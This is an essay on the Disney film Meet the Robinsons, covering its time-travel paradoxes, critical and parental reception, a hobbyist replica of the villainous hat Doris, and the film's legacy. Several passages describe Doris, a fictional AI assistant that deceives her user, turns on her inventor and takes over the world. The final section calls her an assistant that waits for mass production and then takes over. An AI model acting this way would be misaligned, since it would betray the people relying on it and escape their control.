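Ness raised the same difficulty about Goob in Reactor. Lewis goes to the future only because Bowler Hat Guy came back to steal his invention, and he then changes Goob's childhood so that there is no Bowler Hat Guy. One reader replied that this was the standard "stable time loop" paradox, but I think it is nearly the reverse. In a stable loop the events cause one another, but Lewis's vow never to invent the hat would prevent the events that led him to make it. The film comes close to a stable loop when Lewis, visiting the night his mother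 left him, turns out to be the person who knocks on the orphanage door.

Lewis does keep his memories when history changes around him, so he can remember his reason for never inventing the hat even if the events behind it no longer happened. That helps a little, but the film's rules are still inconsistent. As TV Tropes points out, Doris is immune to the changes she makes to history but not to the one Lewis makes.

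A better reply is that the film uses time travel to show a choice. People often act to prevent something they foresee. When they succeed, it never happens, but nobody concludes that they had no reason to act, because they acted on a forecast. The film turns the forecast into a place that Lewis can visit. I find this convincing as a defence of the moral, though it doesn't fix the plot. People outside the film also don't have Lewis's certainty about what they are preventing.

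TV Tropes' contributors also charge that Lewis breaks his own rule about leaving the past alone when he erases Doris. This seems mistaken. He vows never to invent Doris decades before anybody builds her, so he is making a decision about his future. If he breaks the rule anywhere, it is at the baseball field, because he has already lived through that afternoon.

### The promise to Carl

Lewis decides never to invent Doris, but he promises to invent Carl. Both depend on work he hasn't done yet, and he has seen how each turns out. He starts keeping his promise before the film ends, so he has ruled out Doris but not other machines with minds of their own.

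Deciding not to invent something is much easier than inventing it, though. Doris disappears as soon as Lewis says he will never invent her, while Carl will take years and presumably some failed attempts. When Carl asks for more muscles, he assumes that Lewis can improve on a design he has already seen. Lewis could in principle have thought about the hat in the same way, but she was trying to kill him at the time.

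### Is this learning from failure?

Billie might well approve of the vow. Lewis has seen an invention fail about as badly as one can, and he changes his plans because of it. That seems like learning, even though it doesn't lead to another attempt. He also stops berating himself and acts, which Anderson says he finds difficult. And he gives up only the hat, whereas after the science fair he gave up inventing altogether.

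The Robinsons treat their other failures differently. Nobody at dinner proposes abandoning the sandwich machine, and Cornelius kept building prototypes until he had a time machine that worked. Doris doesn't get a second prototype. Lewis learns what she does but not why, and once she is gone there is nothing left to take apart. SOVA's *Keep Moving Forward*, a post on a University of Pittsburgh blog, credits the Robinsons' utopia to curious minds willing to learn from their mistakes. A curious mind also built Doris, but in her case the willingness to learn from the mistake is missing.

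I lean towards calling the vow a justified exception. The Robinsons can celebrate a failure that covers them in jelly because they all survive it and can learn from it. In the future ruled by the hat, the same people can't learn anything. An inventor facing that kind of failure needs a stricter rule than Billie's, perhaps that he should try again only if everyone else can survive his being wrong. Lewis acts as if he believed something like this, but he never says it. The reviewer at Animated Views wanted him to reach "a greater realisation about what he could do to stop Doris" before he did it.

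## How critics and audiences received the film and its robot hat

*Meet the Robinsons* cost $150 million and took $170.5 million worldwide, a poor return given that cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales. Ness wrote in Reactor that it broke even, but that Lasseter cancelled a planned sequel. Critics were mildly favourable. On Rotten Tomatoes, 68% of 143 reviews are positive, and the film's average score on Metacritic is 61 out of 100. Cinema audiences were keener, giving it an A– in polls by the research firm CinemaScore.

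### The reviews

A. O. Scott of the New York Times hated *Meet the Robinsons*, calling it "surely one of the worst theatrically released animated features" from Disney in quite some time. A digest of reviews in The Week lists his complaints, none of which concerns the hat: the plot is full of clichés, the pace is frantic, and Lewis is a composite of Jimmy Neutron, Harry Potter and the small boy in *Jerry Maguire*.

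Kyle Smith of the New York Post ranked it tenth among the films of 2007, and the reviewer for National Review (2007) expected it to become a classic. That reviewer particularly liked what the film teaches about resentment. When Goob considers whether to take responsibility or blame Lewis, he cheerfully blames Lewis, and children can tell that he has chosen badly.

Most of the other reviews fell in between. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inventor-orphan visits the future -in 3-D* (2007) found the film full of ambition and charm, but joked that it embraces failure and "then it fails itself".

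The critics largely agree about what the film is like but disagree about whether they enjoyed it. National Review's reviewer thought the scenes with the family were chaotic "in a good way". Christianity Today's critic, writing in 2007, complained of over-stimulation and compared the whole film to its science-fair judge, who wears caffeine patches that are each as strong as twelve cups of coffee. The contributor of the entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, last updated in 2022, had nearly the opposite complaint, enjoying the strangeness but wanting less of the sentiment that dilutes it.

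### Can a hat be a villain?

Critics wrote little about Doris in these reviews, even though she conquers the world, partly because her villainy is a late twist. DVD Talk's review (2007) describes her as a sentient hat that runs errands for Bowler Hat Guy and "might even have a mind of her own", apparently to avoid spoiling the ending. National Review's reviewer gave the twist away at the start by recommending the film to anyone who planned to see only one movie about "Doris the Evil Hat" that year.

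Other writers attributed Doris's actions to Bowler Hat Guy, a mistake the film encourages for about an hour but corrects by the end. The Christianity Today review treats him as the villain throughout and credits him with the mind-controlled dinosaur. The parents' guide from the Australian Council on Children and the Media (2007) describes him sabotaging the Memory Scanner, although Doris does that alone. The encyclopedia mentions her in brackets, to explain what his hat turns out to be.

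Some critics did like Doris. The short review at Larsen On Film says that the film still feels unfinished after its overhaul, but that most of its smart and funny moments involve "the inept villain and his artificially intelligent hat". The pair remind the reviewer of a comedy team, and he sees them as evidence of Pixar's wit. This is the only one of these reviews that calls Doris artificially intelligent, and it does so in passing while praising the jokes.

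Ness, in Reactor, could not take Doris seriously. She interrupts her own sentence to say that she hates typing the words "a sentient, evil, hat". She grants that Doris has some great moments, but objects, "It's an evil hat". This objection is weak because it only restates the film's premise, and the twist needs a villain whom nobody would suspect.

Her other, better criticism is that the film contains parts of two good films, one about a misfit orphan who finds a family of misfits and another about a hat bent on world conquest. The second, in the right hands, "could easily have become an awesomely bizarre film". Instead, singing frogs and a dinosaur upstage the hat, and the touching scenes don't mix with the zany ones. She seems to object mainly to the film around Doris, which never gives the idea enough room. The reviewer in Christianity Today also noticed an abrupt change in tone when the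 third act turned dark.

Ness's readers disagreed about the hat. One remembered seeing it and thinking that the filmmakers had to be kidding. Another "really liked the evil hat" but guessed that this was a minority view. A third brought up *Larklight*, a series of children's books by Philip Reeve that has a race of villainous hats bent on universal conquest, and a fourth wondered whether both had copied an episode of *The Tick* about a moustache.

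The most interesting remark about Doris comes from DVD Talk's reviewer, who thought he saw a reference to *2001: A Space Odyssey* but doesn't say where. Perhaps he meant her glowing eye, which resembles the red lens of HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that kills most of its crew in that film. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because HAL was also built to look after the people he attacks. But HAL kills to protect the mission he was given, whereas Doris has no interest in her assigned job of straightening ties, and that makes her more worrying.

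### Whether she frightens children

Guides for parents discuss Doris, or at least the scenes she causes, more than the critics do. They disagree about how bad those scenes are.

The Australian council is the strictest. It doesn't recommend the film for children under eight and advises parental guidance up to ten, although Australia's official classifiers rated the film G, for general viewing. The council's guide singles out two sequences with the hats. In one, the possessed Robinsons, their eyes glowing red, corner Lewis. In the other, hundreds of spider-like hats chase him through a factory furnace. The guide also warns that Bowler Hat Guy's first scenes are creepy, partly because of his hat.

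Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates children's entertainment, is slightly more relaxed. Chen, in *Parents' Guide to Meet the Robinsons*, recommends the film from age seven and calls it "sometimes scary". Parents who reviewed it there suggest age six, while children suggest seven. Movie Mom (2007) considers it suitable from kindergarten and describes the danger as "cartoon-style peril, including dinosaur, no one hurt".

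"No one hurt" is accurate only if Carl, a robot, doesn't count as someone, because Doris puts a claw through his chest. The note for parents in the Christianity Today review lists Mr Harrington's emergency injection and a fire ant attack as slapstick, but classes the stabbing of Carl as "violence of a more serious sort", along with the enslavement of humanity. That seems the better classification for a film in which machines have minds.

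There is a little direct evidence of how children reacted. National Review's critic took a six-year-old granddaughter, who found some sequences "pretty frightening", especially towards the end. Parents and children on Common Sense Media also mention scary scenes, though many also say the plot is confusing. DVD Talk's reviewer was comparing the film's eccentric family with a nightmarish one in the *Twilight Zone* film when he called *Meet the Robinsons* "all comedy, no terror", so he probably didn't mean it as advice about six-year-olds. On balance, the Australian council's warning about the hats looks sensible for young children, but its age limit looks a bit high.

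Doris seems to frighten people mainly because of her legs. The Australian guide twice compares the hats to spiders, and one of Ness's readers thought the hat would be very scary to anybody with a spider phobia. The idea behind her, that a helpful product might take over the people who buy it, isn't mentioned as something that could upset an older child. The council thinks nothing in the film is likely to frighten anyone over thirteen. That may be true of the images, but a teenager is more likely than a five-year-old to find the idea disturbing.

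National Review's critic thought the ending could offer frightened children some comfort. Lewis tells Doris that he will never invent her and she vanishes "like smoke", which the critic recommends as a way to dismiss "bad and scary imaginations". This is good advice for a child lying awake, because an imaginary monster depends on the person imagining it. It fits the film less well, because the hats have already enslaved Lewis's family and he needs a time machine before his words can have any effect.

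### Questions for the drive home

In a discussion question printed with its review, Christianity Today asks whether the film shares Lewis's optimistic belief that "some imagination and a little science" are all it takes to improve the world. It also asks what good and bad effects imagination and science have in the film, with specific scenes as evidence.

This is a good question, and hard to answer without Doris. A child might put the Memory Scanner and the buildings that assemble themselves on one side and the Helping Hats on the other. A sharper child might notice that the same man invented the scanner and the hat, and that the scanner helped launch the hat. Another question is whether moving forward is ever a bad thing. Cornelius's storeroom would be a fair answer, although the question seems to have been written with Goob and Lewis's mother in mind.

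The other guides don't raise the subject. Chen suggests that families talk about why failing can be good, how the film portrays orphans and how it compares with Joyce's book. She also invites children to name inventions that would be useful in the future, but says nothing about what might go wrong with them. The Australian council suggests talking about anger and blaming other people, which covers Goob but leaves out his hat.

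The only evidence that anyone has used Doris to teach children about technology is one question in a magazine, which doesn't name her. Teachers and parents may have discussed her with children in this way many times without writing it down.

### The working hat

A group called Team MATRIX Labs built a rough version of DOR-15, a hobby project featured on Raspberry Pi's website. It is a bowler hat containing a small, cheap computer and a circuit board fitted with microphones. Software works out where the loudest sound within a half circle is coming from, and a motor turns the hat to face it. More motors wiggle a set of 3D-printed legs, described in the post as "added creepy". The group published instructions and the files for printing the legs so that others can build the hat.

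The replica hat reproduces only Doris's appearance and her ability to notice people. It has no wishes and can't do anything to its wearer. The post's author calls *Meet the Robinsons* one of Disney's most underrated films and Doris one of its stand-out characters, then asks readers which fictional object they would bring to life. The author doesn't treat Doris as a reason to be careful about what one builds. The two people who commented both wrote "cool".

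### Affection and influence

Affection for the film has lasted longer than its first reception suggested. In 2016 Ness wrote that it was already mostly forgotten, with its merchandise gone from the theme parks. But many of the cast and crew reunited for a two-hour livestream in 2022, and in 2023 Disney included several of its characters in its centenary short, *Once Upon a Studio*. An unofficial concept album came out in February 2026. That July, in *Tom Selleck's Emotional 2000s Sci-Fi Movie Has A Bold View*, Colangelo (2026) called it one of the best films in the Disney canon, while admitting this was "a hot take". Audience reviews on Rotten Tomatoes from the same month still end with "keep moving forward".

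Most of this affection is for the family, the motto and the cheerful version of 2037, and people remember the hat less often. One of Ness's readers could recall only the flying time machine and the joke about the dinosaur. Another said he and his wife run around a museum in Toronto shouting the dinosaur's line about having a big head and little arms, a joke about mind control that they probably enjoy for other reasons.

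Doris doesn't seem to have become a standard example of a robot that turns on people, either. Gardner (2023), in *We, Robots! (Part 23)*, ends a long survey of animated robots on the website Cartoon Research with feature films from 2001 to 2014. He covers Disney's *Treasure Planet* and *Big Hero 6*, and discusses at length the Omnidroid, a robot in *The Incredibles* that learns from its fights until its inventor can't control it. He leaves out Doris, though she would fit well beside the Omnidroid. Gardner asked readers to tell him about robots he had missed, and one named the machines from the *Wallace and Gromit* films, including a robot dog that turns evil. Several argued about which Disney animated feature had the first robot, and one pointed out that William Joyce had designed the characters in *Robots*, but nobody mentioned *Meet the Robinsons*, which is based on a book by Joyce.

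AI researchers sometimes draw on fiction. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) turned the decisions of fictional machines into questions for testing AI models, using 824 novels, films, television programmes and science books. The examples they work through come from *WALL-E*, *The Terminator*, *2001* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Only 21.2% of the fictional machines' choices matched what human judges wanted, so Doris's conduct is fairly typical of the genre. Even a film's inclusion among the 824 works would be little evidence of its influence, because the researchers had a language model list them from memory.

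Searches of news and research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no commentary linking Doris to AI. This is a little surprising, since she is an assistant that deceives the person using her, waits until she is in mass production and then takes over. So far there is no evidence that the film has shaped the debate about AI.

The film may have had an influence that nobody has written about. A child who saw it at seven would now be about twenty-six, and some of those children must have become engineers. Perhaps a few remember the hat when they decide what to build, but nobody seems to have asked them.
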